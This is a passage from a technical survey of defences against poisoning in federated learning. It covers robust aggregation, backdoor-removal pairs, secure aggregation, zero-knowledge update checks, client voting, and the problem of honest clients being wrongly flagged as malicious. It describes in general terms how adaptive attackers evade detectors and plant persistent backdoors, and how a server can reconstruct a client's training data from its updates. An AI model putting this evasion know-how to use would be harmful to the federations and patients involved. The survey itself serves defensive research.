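The guarantee has some demanding assumptions. The harm from a fooled rule must be limited, which excludes plain averaging. The server must also know the maximum number of malicious clients, who must be a minority. The required progress $\beta$ can't stay above a fixed positive value until the end of training, because the slope of the loss shrinks towards zero as the model approaches its best state. A further theorem shows that training converges under a generalised version of Krum, even with heterogeneous data, but its error bound loosens as the number of clients grows.

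Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues tested MixTailor on the digits and CIFAR-10 with 12 clients, two of them malicious. The pool held 64 rules, 16 from each of four families: Krum, the median of each parameter, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) and Bulyan, which applies other rules in two stages. On the digits, MixTailor stayed within 2% of the accuracy of a server that knew which updates were honest and averaged only those. Krum and the median each failed against attacks designed for them. There was always a rule in the pool that did better than MixTailor, but an operator who didn't know which attack was coming couldn't have chosen it in advance.

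A tougher attacker adjusted its updates every round:

| Method | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Honest updates only | 97.6% to 97.7% |
| MixTailor | 91.8% to 92.6% |
| Median | 85% to 87% |
| Krum | 83% to 85% |

This attacker knew which rule it faced when the defence was Krum or the median, but with MixTailor it picked one rule from the pool at random each round and tailored its attack to that rule. An attacker who looked for updates that do harm under every rule in the pool might do better. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues reply that this takes much more computation and that they know of no efficient method guaranteed to succeed, though this does not prove that none exists.

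To see how much protection the random choice gives, imagine a server that draws from four rules for 200 rounds. An attack fitted to one rule will meet it in 50 rounds on average, and in about 95% of training runs the number will lie between 38 and 62. In the other 150 rounds or so, the attack faces a rule it wasn't designed for. That sounds like a reduction of three quarters, but the real protection can be much smaller:

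- One attack may work against several rules. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues found that the geometric median can fall to attacks designed for Krum and the median. An attack that fools two of the four rules succeeds in about 100 rounds.
- Adding similar rules doesn't help much. If an attack fools all 16 versions of Krum in the pool of 64, it still succeeds in a quarter of rounds, as it would with a pool of four.
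- Fifty rounds may be plenty for a backdoor. As FLTracer's tests showed, honest training is slow to erase one. MixTailor is meant for untargeted attacks, and its designers exclude backdoors explicitly.

The draw must also stay unpredictable until the clients have submitted their updates. Announcing the rule afterwards does no harm in itself, because each draw is independent of the next.

### Hammer and Anvil against a fully informed attacker

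*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a two-stage defence against backdoors. The "anvil" is a detector or robust aggregation rule that removes or limits updates far from the honest ones. The "hammer" then erases weakly embedded backdoors by training the new global model a little further on a small clean dataset held by the server.

Fenaux and colleagues' argument depends on the distance $\delta$ between the average malicious update and the average honest one. The anvil stops every backdoor with a distance above some value $\delta_1$, because those updates stand out. The hammer removes every backdoor with a distance below $\delta_2$, because small changes are easy to undo without damaging the rest of the model. If $\delta_1$ is 5 and $\delta_2$ is 3, backdoors with distances between 3 and 5 survive both defences, but none survive if a better hammer raises $\delta_2$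 to 6. They conjecture that some pairs of hammer and anvil leave no gap.

This is a useful guide to combining defences, but it simplifies a great deal. Two updates equally far from the honest average can have very different effects, depending on which parameters they change. The paper supports its main propositions with informal reasoning and the conjecture with experiments.

The attacker in the experiments knows the aggregation rule, its settings and every honest client's update for the round before it sends its own. This is far more than a real attacker is likely to know. The reasoning, as in cryptography, is that a defence that survives this attacker will survive weaker ones. The paper doesn't list the server's clean dataset among the things the attacker knows, so that dataset is the closest equivalent to a secret key.

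With this knowledge, the attacker broke all seven of the existing or single-stage defences that Fenaux and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, and never needed more than 4 of the 20 clients. Adding the hammer changed the results as follows:

| Anvil | Malicious clients needed, anvil alone | Malicious clients needed with the hammer | Backdoor success with the hammer | Accuracy with the hammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
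| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 14% | 75% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 27% | 76% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 36% | 80% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 68% | 84% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 85% | 79% |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94% | 81% |

Multi-Metrics compares clients on three distance measures and keeps the 30% with the best scores. Norm bounding shortens long updates, and median of means averages updates in random groups before taking the median. The last two methods limit each client's influence without rejecting anyone, and their pairs all failed. The three successful pairs each start with a method that rejects whole updates and so labels clients.

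Fenaux and colleagues call the three successful pairs undefeated in every setting they tested, including heterogeneous data and handwritten digits, but they count a backdoor as successful only if it works on at least half of its target inputs. With 8 malicious clients, backdoors against these pairs still worked on 12% to 38% of target inputs across all settings. On CIFAR-10, most older attacks that didn't adapt to the defence worked on only 3% to 4%. Cutting the success rate from nearly 100% to 38% is a large improvement, but the attacker still has a usable backdoor.

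The defence can also reduce the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 8 malicious clients, adding it to FLAME lowered accuracy from 80% to 75%, and adding it to Krum lowered accuracy from 80% to 76%. With Multi-Metrics, accuracy rose by one percentage point. The server also needs clean data. In the experiments it had 2,000 pictures, or 4% of the training data, slightly less than an average client held. A coordinating hospital could supply that much from its own records, but a phone company that has promised not to collect its users' photographs might struggle to do so.

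Fenaux and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks on it. They reused their attacks on the anvils, arguing that an attack that is optimal against an anvil is also optimal against the pair. That follows only if the theory of distances is right and the original attacks were optimal, which the paper doesn't prove. An independent team trying to break the pairs would be a much better test. Fenaux and colleagues also predict that MESAS, which held up well in Krauß and Dmitrienko's own tests, would fail against a fully informed attacker. They couldn't check this because the code isn't public, so secrecy also makes defences harder to test.

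### What this means for disclosing labels

An attacker who knows the detection rule, its settings and every honest update can work out the label of any update before sending it, if the detector uses no other inputs. Telling this attacker its labels afterwards therefore gives it no new information. If a defence withstands such an attacker, the operator can tell each client its own label without making poisoning easier. Testing against a fully informed attacker can therefore sometimes replace the four-condition experiment in the previous section.

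A detector that fails against a fully informed attacker may still stop a real one, who sees only the updates of the clients it controls. An operator who rejected every detector that failed this test would have few left, and using those might lower accuracy by several points. But if the operator uses a detector that fails the test, some of its protection depends on what attackers don't know, and revealing labels could help them learn it.

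Under Kerckhoffs's principle, security shouldn't depend on hiding the method. An operator can follow the principle and still withhold labels as an extra obstacle, but it would be a mistake to treat that obstacle as the main defence in a federation where the same attacker can try 200 times.

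## The case for hiding individual clients from the operator too

An operator who keeps detection results from clients still sees every client's update, and an update can expose the client's training data. Some researchers therefore want the server to learn only the sum of the updates. There would then be no labels identifying malicious clients to leak, but the operator would also lose its usual means of finding poisoned updates, since dashboards such as VADAF and tracing tools such as FLForensics require access to each update separately.

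### What a single update can reveal

If a client trains on one record, its update can reveal the whole record. Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk as $w \cdot x + b$, where $x$ holds the patient's age and blood pressure, and training reduces half the squared error. If the learning rate is $\alpha$ and the prediction is too high by $e$, one training step changes $w$ by $-\alpha e x$ and $b$ by $-\alpha e$. Dividing the first change by the second gives $x$. A client that sends changes of (−0.062, −0.150) for $w$ and −0.001 for $b$ has revealed that its patient is 62 and has a blood pressure of 150.

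Clients normally train on many records, so the server cannot recover them by simple division, but it may be able to find them by search. *MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which the server starts with made-up examples and adjusts them until they would produce the update it received. The attack can recover images almost pixel by pixel and text word by word. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues add that an operator such as a phone company may know who each client is, so it could attach a name to a recovered record.

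### How secure aggregation works

In secure aggregation, each client adds a random number (a mask) to every parameter of its update, and the clients choose the masks so that they cancel in the sum. Google proposed the best-known protocol in 2017. If client $i$ has the update $u_i$ and the mask $r_i$, it sends

$$y_i = u_i + r_i \bmod q, \qquad \text{where } \sum_i r_i = 0 \bmod q$$

"Mod $q$" means that numbers wrap around at $q$, like hours on a clock.

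Suppose there are three clients, A, B and C, a model with one parameter, and $q = 100$. Each pair secretly agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 27, A and C on 61, and B and C on 88.

| Client | Update | Mask | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 27 + 61 = 88 | 91 |
| B | 5 | −27 + 88 = 61 | 66 |
| C | 4 | −61 − 88 = −149, which wraps to 51 | 55 |
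| Sum | 12 | 200, which wraps to 0 | 212, which wraps to 12 |

The server gets the correct sum of 12 but learns nothing else. Every mask from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so A's 91 could hide any update.

Suppose C is malicious and sends an update of 40 instead of 4. With the same masks, the server receives 91, 66 and 91, which add up to 48 after wrapping. An operator who expected a sum of around 12 might suspect poisoning but couldn't tell which client was responsible. A and C sent the same masked number, so Krum would treat them as the most similar pair, although their updates are 3 and 40. Any score based on the masked numbers, and any label derived from it, is meaningless. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation disables every countermeasure that relies on the server examining individual updates.

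The protection depends on how many honest clients are in the sum. If B and C told the server their updates, it could subtract them from the sum to find A's. Google's protocol lets the server decrypt the result only if enough clients take part, for example 100 or 1,000, but a federation of five hospitals is too small to meet a threshold that high.

Clients could instead add noise to their updates, which the server could still compare. But Blanco-Justicia and colleagues judged in 2020 that enough noise to protect the data would make the model too inaccurate.

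### Checking hidden updates against a rule

A client can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update satisfies a rule without revealing the update. *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) uses such proofs to remove updates that break the rule and add up the rest.

The server first publishes the rule, such as a limit on the update's length. Each client then splits its update into shares, one for every client. To share the number 7 among three clients, a client could choose a random line that starts at 7, such as $7 + 3x$, and give out the line's heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. One share reveals nothing, because a line from any starting point could pass through it, but any two shares determine the line and therefore the 7. If another client shares the number 5 as 7, 9 and 11, the three clients can add their shares to get 17, 22 and 27. These lie on a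 line that starts at 12, the sum of the two secrets.

EIFFeL uses curves that take more shares to reconstruct, so that malicious clients can't work out a secret by pooling their shares. The clients use their shares to check one another's proofs, and the server combines the results. The extra shares let the server correct for clients that lie about a check. With 100 clients, EIFFeL tolerates up to 32 malicious ones.

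The server posts a list of the clients that failed on a public board, where every participant, including any attacker, can see the complete list. An attacker learns nothing new about its own clients from the list, because the rule and its parameters are public. An honest hospital can check its own update against the rule and, if the update fails, look for the fault in its data. If the server lists a client wrongly, that client can prove the mistake from the public records, and the other clients then abort the round.

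However, EIFFeL only supports rules that judge each update separately, so it can't use rules like Krum that compare clients' updates. It also includes in the total any malicious update that passes the rule. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that honest clients always pass, which may not hold for a hospital with unusual patients. They also assume that the server won't approve a malicious client's invalid update, because doing so would defeat the server's own purpose. That assumption is weaker if the coordinator is also a client.

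*RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) focuses on limiting the size of updates. Each client sends its masked update with a proof that the size is within the limit. The server checks the proof and, if it fails, discards the update and flags the client as corrupt. The operator therefore knows who failed and doesn't need to tell the other participants. Honest clients know the limit and shrink their updates to fit, so a failed check suggests cheating or broken software, whereas a high Krum score may only mean unusual data.

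The limit has to follow the size of honest updates, which shrink as training goes on. One method in RoFL has clients report the lengths of their updates and sets the limit at 1.5 times the median. The server learns one number about each client this way, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

A limit on update size works well against an attacker who can act in only one round. In Lycklama and colleagues' tests without a limit, one malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by sending a greatly enlarged update. A suitable limit prevented this, even when the attacker knew the limit.

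The limit did not stop patient attackers whose backdoors targeted rare inputs, such as sevens written in the European style. Honest clients have few examples of these, so their training does little to correct the model. One malicious client that took part in every round got such a backdoor to work half the time after about 75 rounds on digits and 500 on CIFAR-10. In the same test, backdoors on common inputs worked less than 10% of the time. But when about 27% of the clients in each round were malicious, a common-input backdoor on digits also worked more than half the time.

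Lycklama and colleagues argue that when the server picks clients from a huge population of phones, an attacker is unlikely to be present in so many rounds. But in a federation of organisations, a malicious member could take part in all 200 rounds.

### Grouping hidden updates

MUDGUARD, a system by Wang and colleagues, compares clients' updates without revealing them. Each client splits its update among at least three servers so no single server can read it. The servers use encrypted calculations to measure how similar the updates are in direction and size, then sort the clients into groups. They add up each group's updates separately and return a different result to each group.

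The servers don't have to decide which group is malicious. This helps when most clients are attackers, because a rule that trusts the largest group would then choose the wrong one. Ideally, the honest clients keep training an uncorrupted model together while the attackers poison their own.

No client formally fails in MUDGUARD, so nobody receives a list of malicious clients. But an attacker whose clients get back different results knows that the servers have put them in different groups, and can check each result for the backdoor.

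A malicious update gets past the defence if it is similar enough to honest updates to be grouped with them. In Wang and colleagues' tests, backdoors worked on 0% to 5% of target inputs, even when attackers adapted to the defence. Under untargeted attacks, accuracy was about 0.8% below that of ordinary federated learning with only honest clients.

A grouping mistake can also harm an honest client's privacy. If the servers put one hospital in a group with nine attackers, the attackers can subtract their own updates from the group's result and recover the hospital's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. A false alarm in an ordinary detector removes an honest client's influence on the model, but a grouping mistake could expose patient data.

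The table shows who learns about failures and how much overhead the protection added in tests. The overhead figures are not directly comparable because the tests used different models and computers.

| System | Who learns which clients failed | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| EIFFeL | Server and all participants | 2.4 seconds per round for 100 clients learning digits |
| RoFL | Server | For 8,192 parameters, 5.5 seconds per client to prove the limit and 0.57 seconds for the server to check each proof |
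| MUDGUARD | Nobody receives a verdict, but clients can infer something from the results they get back | 48 seconds and 5.9 gigabytes per round on CIFAR-10, compared with 24 seconds and 0.76 gigabytes for ordinary federated learning |

EIFFeL and RoFL take longer as the model grows. At the rate RoFL reports for a 16-processor cloud machine, each client would need about three minutes for a network of 273,000 parameters. To save time, the server can check a random sample of parameters, which it picks only after the clients can no longer change their updates. If 1% of the parameters broke the limit, a sample of 1,000 would miss them all less than once in 20,000 tries. This shortcut works only when the limit applies to each parameter separately, and it could miss a violation confined to a few parameters.

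EIFFeL's running time also grows with the square of the number of clients, so ten times as many clients would take about 100 times as long. The protocol might be fast enough for 50 hospitals but not for thousands of phones in a round.

The main obstacle to deploying MUDGUARD is organisational, because more than half of its servers must be honest. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues consider even two independent servers unrealistic for a company like Meta, which would need a partner such as Google to do an equal share of the work. A consortium of hospitals might find this arrangement easier, since several members could each run a server.

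### Letting clients vote on the global model

The server can also leave the updates hidden and test the global model instead. It usually has little data for this, but the clients have plenty. *BaFFLe* (Andreina, Marson and colleagues, 2020) proposes that clients vote on whether each new global model looks poisoned.

After each round, the server sends the new model to ten randomly chosen clients, along with the most recent models that passed earlier votes. Each voter tests them on its own data. For every class $y$, it calculates how two kinds of error changed from the previous model $f$ to the new model $f'$:

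$$v^s_y = \mathrm{err}^s_y(f) - \mathrm{err}^s_y(f'), \qquad v^t_y = \mathrm{err}^t_y(f) - \mathrm{err}^t_y(f')$$

Here $\mathrm{err}^s_y$ is the share of the voter's examples that belong to class $y$ but the model puts in another class, and $\mathrm{err}^t_y$ is the share that the model wrongly puts in class $y$. Suppose a voter has 500 pictures, and the number of cars the model mistakes for something else rises from 5 to 15, so $\mathrm{err}^s_{\text{car}}$ rises from 1% to 3%. If that error changed by at most 0.4 percentage points in recent rounds, the new model stands out.

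The voter compares the whole set of changes with those from earlier rounds, using a standard measure of how isolated a point is from its neighbours. If the new model is more of an outlier than recent accepted models were on average, the voter rejects it. When at least $k$ voters reject the model ($k = 5$ in the main tests), the server discards the round and returns to the previous model.

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and three ways of dividing the data between clients and server. The backdoor made the model classify cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. None of the voters had such pictures, so they could notice only the backdoor's side effects on other images.

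| Who votes | Attacks missed | Clean rounds wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Clients | 0% | 2.1% to 2.9% |
| Clients and server | 0% | 2.9% to 4.3% |
| Server | 0% | 11.4% to 19.3% |

The clients' data helped to avoid false alarms. On handwritten characters, with 3,550 clients, the voting clients made no mistakes. But each run included only three attacks, and the results depended on how many earlier models the voters received. The table shows results for 20 earlier models. With 10, BaFFLe missed every attack on the handwritten characters, and with 30, voting by clients alone missed 20% to 60% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

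BaFFLe also worked well against attackers who knew the method and its settings. Clients and the server voting together caught all of these attacks, while clients voting alone missed 11% in one of the three data splits. The attackers could test a poisoned model on their own pictures but not on the voters' pictures.

Attackers may be among the voters, however. They can approve a poisoned model or object to a clean one. Andreina and colleagues require the honest voters who notice an attack to outnumber the malicious voters. If there are $n$ voters, of whom $m$ are malicious, and a share $\rho$ of the honest ones judge wrongly, this means

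$$(1-\rho)(n-m) > m, \qquad \text{or} \qquad m < \frac{(1-\rho)\,n}{2-\rho}$$

With ten voters and half of the honest ones mistaken, the number of malicious voters $m$ must be below 3.33, so BaFFLe tolerates three. This limit is calculated and was not tested, because the experiments included no voters who lied. With three malicious voters, the threshold of five objections would also be too high. Only three or four of the seven honest voters would object, so the poisoned model would pass.

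Random selection will sometimes put several malicious clients on the panel. If 10 of 100 clients are malicious, a panel of ten includes four or more of them in about 0.8% of rounds. If 20 are malicious, this happens in 11% of rounds.

BaFFLe produces no label for any client, but voters can see from the list of accepted models whether an earlier round passed, so an attacker learns only the outcome of the whole round. Each voter has to download about 200 megabytes of earlier models, though Andreina and colleagues say compression could reduce this to 20. The method also needs a fairly stable model, and even in the test of early training, they switched it on only after about 500 rounds.

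### Recent research and current practice

Researchers have not yet settled how well a server can detect poisoning with less information. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, Palit (2025) trained a program to raise or lower each client's influence according to three signals: the update's direction, size, and effect on accuracy. When Palit removed signals, the global model stayed about as accurate on ordinary pictures, but backdoors worked more often and detection got worse.

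That is the expected result, but the test only imitated secure aggregation. The remaining signals still came from individual updates, which real secure aggregation would hide. The simulation had only ten clients, and detection was poor to begin with. In another of Palit's tests, the program rated a malicious client as more suspicious than an honest one only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

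Palit writes that modern deployments often use secure aggregation, but doesn't name any. Some of the newest detectors, including FedMAST and FACDVis from 2026, still need access to each client's update. The organisations in Kuo and colleagues' interviews trusted their coordinators, so they may feel less need to hide updates from them.

### When the operator cannot name the source

A strong objection to hiding individual clients is that an operator who knows a round contains poison, but not who sent it, may have to throw away the whole round. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues make the same point when they explain why EIFFeL removes invalid updates as well as detecting them. If it only detected them, a single malicious client could stop the training by sending an invalid update every round.

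When BaFFLe's voters detect an attack, the server discards the whole round, including the honest clients' work. Suppose 10 of 100 clients are malicious, they attack whenever they can, and the server picks ten clients per round. About 67% of rounds would then include an attacker, and the server would discard all of them even if the voters never made a mistake. EIFFeL and RoFL avoid this loss for updates that break their rules, but they can't trace a backdoor that passes their checks.

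Blanco-Justicia and colleagues propose a compromise that hides who made each update from the server but not the update itself. A client hands its update to another client, which either submits it to the server or passes it on. As with updates sent through Tor, the server can reject a bad update without knowing who made it. This protects privacy only if the updates don't reveal names, faces or other identifying details. The operator also couldn't tell a hospital that its scans were mislabelled, or stop an attacker from trying again in the next round.

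Even with secure aggregation, the operator usually knows which clients took part in each round. It could compare the lists for rejected rounds, much as Zeng and colleagues do when tracing backdoors. If there is one attacker among 100 clients and the server picks ten per round, an honest client has about a 9% chance of being in a given rejected round and less than a 0.1% chance of being in all of the first three. After three rejections, the attacker would usually be the only suspect left. False alarms and additional attackers would make the comparison less reliable.

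Comparing lists doesn't help if the same 20 organisations take part in every round. The operator could instead leave out half the suspects and see whether the voters still reject the model. By halving the suspects each time, it could find a single attacker in at most five rounds, provided the votes were right and the attacker kept attacking. An attacker who behaved honestly during the search would escape, and the operator might blame an honest organisation instead.

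## How far a "malicious" label can be trusted

An operator can act sensibly on "malicious" labels only if most of them are right. Detectors measure how unusual an update is, but an update can be unusual for many reasons besides malice.

### Why detectors flag honest clients

Some honest clients send bad updates by accident. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) lists causes such as faulty hardware, miscalibrated imaging equipment and mistakes in matching a hospital's diagnoses to the federation's categories. Dropping such an update protects the global model, but the right response to the hospital is technical help rather than legal action.

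An honest client can be labelled malicious even when nothing is wrong with its data. *FedPCA* (2025) points out that clients with rare data and clients with wrongly labelled data look alike during training, because the global model makes larger errors on both. A filter that removes clients with a high loss therefore removes rare data too. Giving these clients more weight, to treat them fairly, also gives more weight to wrongly labelled data.

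Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, show that in one kind of federated learning the size of an update cannot settle the matter even in principle. In this version, clients that the model serves badly get more influence. A client with loss $F_i$ and ordinary update $\Delta_i$ sends

$$u_i = F_i^{\,q}\,\Delta_i$$

where $q$ sets how strongly the system favours such clients. The server sees only the product. With $q = 1$ and a single parameter, an honest client with a loss of 2 and an update of 0.1 sends 0.2. An attacker with a loss of 0.5 who has enlarged its update from 0.1 to 0.4 also sends 0.2.

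Sun and colleagues tested a filter that rejects the largest updates. Among the fifth of honest updates with the highest loss, it rejected 22% to 36% on average, depending on the dataset, and 70% to 92% under the worst attack. Their own method also checks whether an update looks like a plausible mixture of the classes in a small labelled dataset on the server. It rejected at most 10% of these honest updates on average, but 68% under one attack on a model that classifies news articles.

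It is hard to predict which hospitals' updates will look unusual, even when every hospital is honest. Malkani tested robust aggregation on medical datasets from four to six sites, all honest. On heart disease data, taking the median gave the smallest hospital, in Switzerland with 30 training patients, about half the influence of an equal share. On skin images, the median also gave the largest centre about half an equal share, although it held 53% of the training data, and Krum gave it no influence. The sites that lost influence under the median were those whose updates lay furthest from the others, whatever their size. Malkani measured influence rather than labels, but a detector that scores updates by distance would probably flag the same sites.

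### How often it happens

*Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on five image datasets with heterogeneous data. One test had no malicious clients, so every flag was a mistake. The table gives the share of honest clients that five of the detectors flagged per round, calculated from their published accuracy.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Range over the five datasets |
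|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 35% to 44% |
| FLDetector | 35% | 32% to 48% |
| FLTrust | 18% | 11% to 25% |
| DeepSight | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| SafeFL (clustering version) | 0% | 0% to 2% |

SafeFL is Dou and colleagues' own detector. The server makes artificial training data from the first 25 or 30 global models, measures each client's loss on that data, and accepts the largest group of clients with similar losses. SafeFL's results need independent confirmation because the reported accuracy of a second version is inconsistent with how that version works. It flags every client whose loss is above the median, so without attackers it should be wrong about half of them, but Dou and colleagues report that it was right about 94% on CIFAR-10.

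In Subramanian and colleagues' main tests, FedMAST, the 2026 detector with secret thresholds, wrongly rejected 4% to 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack. The detectors they compared it with rejected 18% to 65%. In further tests with more heterogeneous data, FedMAST rejected 24% to 29%.

As in the main tests, the errors repeatedly affected the same clients. In one test with strongly heterogeneous data, FedMAST rejected five honest clients' updates 83% of the time and other honest clients' updates 19% of the time. Nothing obvious set the five apart, and the most common class made up 43% of their data, compared with 46% for clients overall. The operator would not have noticed a problem in the global model, because its accuracy fell only from 95.7% to 95.3%.

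Operators' settings can also cause false alarms. If a detector rejects a preset number of updates, as DnC does, and there are fewer attackers than expected, it will reject honest clients' updates to reach that number. Sun and colleagues left FUSE set to expect four attackers while reducing the actual number from four to zero. Accuracy hardly changed, but in the worst case the filter preserved only 61% of honest clients' fairness weighting, down from 84%.

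### Why most flagged clients may be honest

Even a detector with a low error rate can be wrong about most of the clients it flags. Suppose 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, and a detector catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. On average, it flags 9.5 malicious clients and 49.5 honest ones, so only 16% of the flagged clients are malicious.

In general, if a share $\pi$ of clients is malicious, and the detector catches a share $t$ of them and wrongly flags a share $f$ of honest clients, the chance that a flagged client is malicious is

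$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

The answer depends heavily on $\pi$, which the operator doesn't know:

| Malicious clients among 1,000 | Malicious clients flagged | Honest clients flagged | Share of flagged clients that are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 300 | 285 | 35 | 89% |

Dou and colleagues made 30% of clients malicious in their standard tests. If a detector looks trustworthy under those conditions, five out of six of its flags could still be wrong in a federation where attackers are rare. For 90% of its flags to be correct when 10 of 1,000 clients are attackers, a detector could wrongly flag only about one honest client in 1,000. At best, FedMAST wrongly flagged about one honest update in 24.

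The same arithmetic applies to a single hospital. If the operator had good reason to believe there was a 1% chance that the hospital was malicious, a flag from this detector should raise that to 16%. That is enough to justify a closer look, but not nearly enough to justify an accusation.

In one test of FedMAST, each round had one malicious client and nine honest ones. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, but also 15% of honest updates, or about 1.4 per round. More than half of the updates it rejected were therefore honest.

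As with FLTracer, repeated judgements make matters worse if one flag is enough to condemn a client. At a 5% error rate, with independent errors, an honest client's chance of at least one flag in 20 rounds is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 64\%$$

An operator can demand more evidence by labeling a client malicious only after five flags in 20 rounds. An honest client would reach that threshold only 0.26% of the time, while a malicious client caught in 95% of rounds would almost always reach it. In the federation of 1,000, all 10 attackers and two or three honest clients would be labeled malicious, so about 80% of those labels would be correct.

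That improvement depends on the errors being independent, and FedMAST's were not. It rejected five honest clients 83% of the time, and they would meet the five-flag rule almost every time. Waiting for repeated flags clears honest clients that were flagged by chance, but it strengthens the case against honest clients whose data are always unusual. Comparing each client with its own past, as FLTracer does, should help some of these clients, and Subramanian and colleagues suggest adjusting the detector to each client.

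### When attackers outnumber honest clients in a round

Many detectors assume that most updates in a round are honest. That assumption can fail even when attackers are a small minority of the federation, if the server picks few clients per round.

In the simulation in *Visualizing the Shadows*, the server picks 5 of 50 clients. If 5 of the 50 are malicious and the server picks at random, the chance that at least three of those picked are malicious is

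$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \frac{\binom{5}{k}\binom{45}{5-k}}{\binom{50}{5}} = \frac{10{,}126}{2{,}118{,}760} \approx 0.5\%$$

That is about one round in a training run of 200. But the server picks attackers more often if they are always online. At Zhang and colleagues' setting of a 0.7 chance that any picked client is malicious, the probability of a malicious majority, treating the picks as independent, becomes

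$$\sum_{k=3}^{5} \binom{5}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{5-k} \approx 84\%$$

or about 167 rounds out of 200. For comparison, if 30 of the 50 clients were malicious and the server picked at random, they would have a majority in 69% of rounds. Five attackers who are always available could therefore outvote honest clients more often than 30 attackers with ordinary habits.

When most clients are malicious, a detector can invert its labels. Suppose two honest clients send +0.02 and +0.03, and three malicious ones send −0.98, −1.00 and −1.02. The median is −0.98, so a rule that flags updates more than 0.5 away from it flags both honest clients and clears all three attackers. An operator who expelled the flagged clients would increase the attackers' majority. A detector can also invert its labels when attackers are a minority, as FLDetector did in Jia and colleagues' tests with only 20% of clients malicious.

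FedMAST checks for inversion. It keeps a record of updates it accepted in earlier rounds and measures how far the current updates are from that record. If the accepted updates are on average much further away than the rejected ones, it discards its decisions and chooses again, starting with the updates closest to the record. This helps only if the record contains no malicious updates. In the main tests, Subramanian and colleagues gave FedMAST a record of 50 rounds without attacks, which a new federation wouldn't have.

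A simpler precaution is to limit how often each client takes part. If no client could join more than one round in ten, the five attackers would fill at most a tenth of the places on average, however long they stayed online. The limit would be impractical for six hospitals that all need to take part in every round.

### What a wrong label costs

If the operator wrongly expels a hospital, the hospital loses access to a model trained partly on its patients' data. Malkani compared models trained with and without each site and tested them on that site's patients. In the worst cases, leaving the site out lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on heart disease and 42 on skin images. The loss depends on the site and the aggregation method. When one centre's data completely determined the skin-image model, the other centres lost less than one percentage point by leaving.

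Wrongly expelling a hospital can also hurt the others. When the server used the median, accuracy for the other hospitals fell by 19.1 points if Cleveland, the largest of the four heart disease sites, was absent, and by 18.8 points on average if it stayed and attacked. Nearly all the damage came from losing Cleveland's honest data, so expelling it over a false label would have hurt the others about as much as a real attack. Malkani used simple models and only a few sites, and with plain averaging the attacks did considerable damage beyond the loss of honest data. Still, expulsion isn't a safe default in a federation this small.

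A false label could also harm a hospital's reputation and contracts, and start a dispute between partners who will need each other again. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that badly designed incentives can punish honest clients who don't conform, and that existing approaches often undervalue or exclude clients with rare or minority data.

A phone user loses less from a single wrong label and probably never hears of it. The harm comes from many similar mistakes. If a detector regularly rejects updates from people who write in a minority dialect, the keyboard will keep predicting their words badly, although no individual user has much to complain about. Requiring repeated flags before labelling a client malicious can't help if each phone supplies only one update.

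Some detectors therefore limit the consequences of a flag. SafeFL ignores a flagged client's update only for that round. Dou and colleagues explain that removing clients permanently could exclude honest ones. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) presents a detector that tracks how clients' loss changes over time. It temporarily reduces flagged clients' influence without excluding them, and lets them regain trust if they behave stably. In a test on handwritten digits with malicious clients, the final model was 84% accurate, compared with 41% for plain averaging.

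Automatic recovery suits a hospital with a temporary fault, such as a scanner since repaired. It helps less if a client's unusual data makes its updates look suspicious and a detector rejects the client 83% of the time, because the data will be just as unusual next month.

### Telling flagged clients and hearing appeals

A notice lets an honest hospital repair its data or dispute the label, but it also gives information to any attacker who receives one. How much this helps the attacker depends on how often the operator sends notices and how much detail they contain.

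An operator could send notices only every 20 rounds, and only to clients flagged in at least half of those rounds. An organisation that joined all 200 rounds would then get at most ten yes-or-no answers instead of 200. If FedMAST's error rates stayed constant and its errors were otherwise independent, an honest client that it rejected 19% of the time would receive a mistaken notice in about one 20-round period in 600. An honest client that it rejected 83% of the time would almost always receive a notice, as would an attacker caught in 95% of rounds, who would learn almost nothing from it.

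An attacker who evaded detection about half the time would learn more, and an attacker with several clients could make each behave differently and compare the notices. The delay and the small number of answers would slow these experiments but not prevent them.

Honest hospitals could find some of their own mistakes without being told that the detector had flagged them. The operator could ask every hospital, flagged or not, to check its scanners and diagnosis codes on fixed dates. An attacker would learn nothing from a request that went to everyone, but hospitals with no faults would have extra work.

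A hospital with unusual patients would pass such a check and still have its updates rejected, so it needs a way to contest the decision. In *Visualizing the Shadows*, Zhang and colleagues recommend that operators either exclude suspicious clients or subject them to "further scrutiny", but they don't describe what that would involve.

EIFFeL, which checks hidden updates against a public rule, comes closer to offering an appeal, because a client can prove that the server wrongly listed it as failing. But the proof shows only that the server misapplied the rule. An honest hospital whose unusual data break the rule cannot contest the result under EIFFeL, even if the rule is unfair to it. Other systems may offer more, and a federation's contract can provide for a review that the software lacks.

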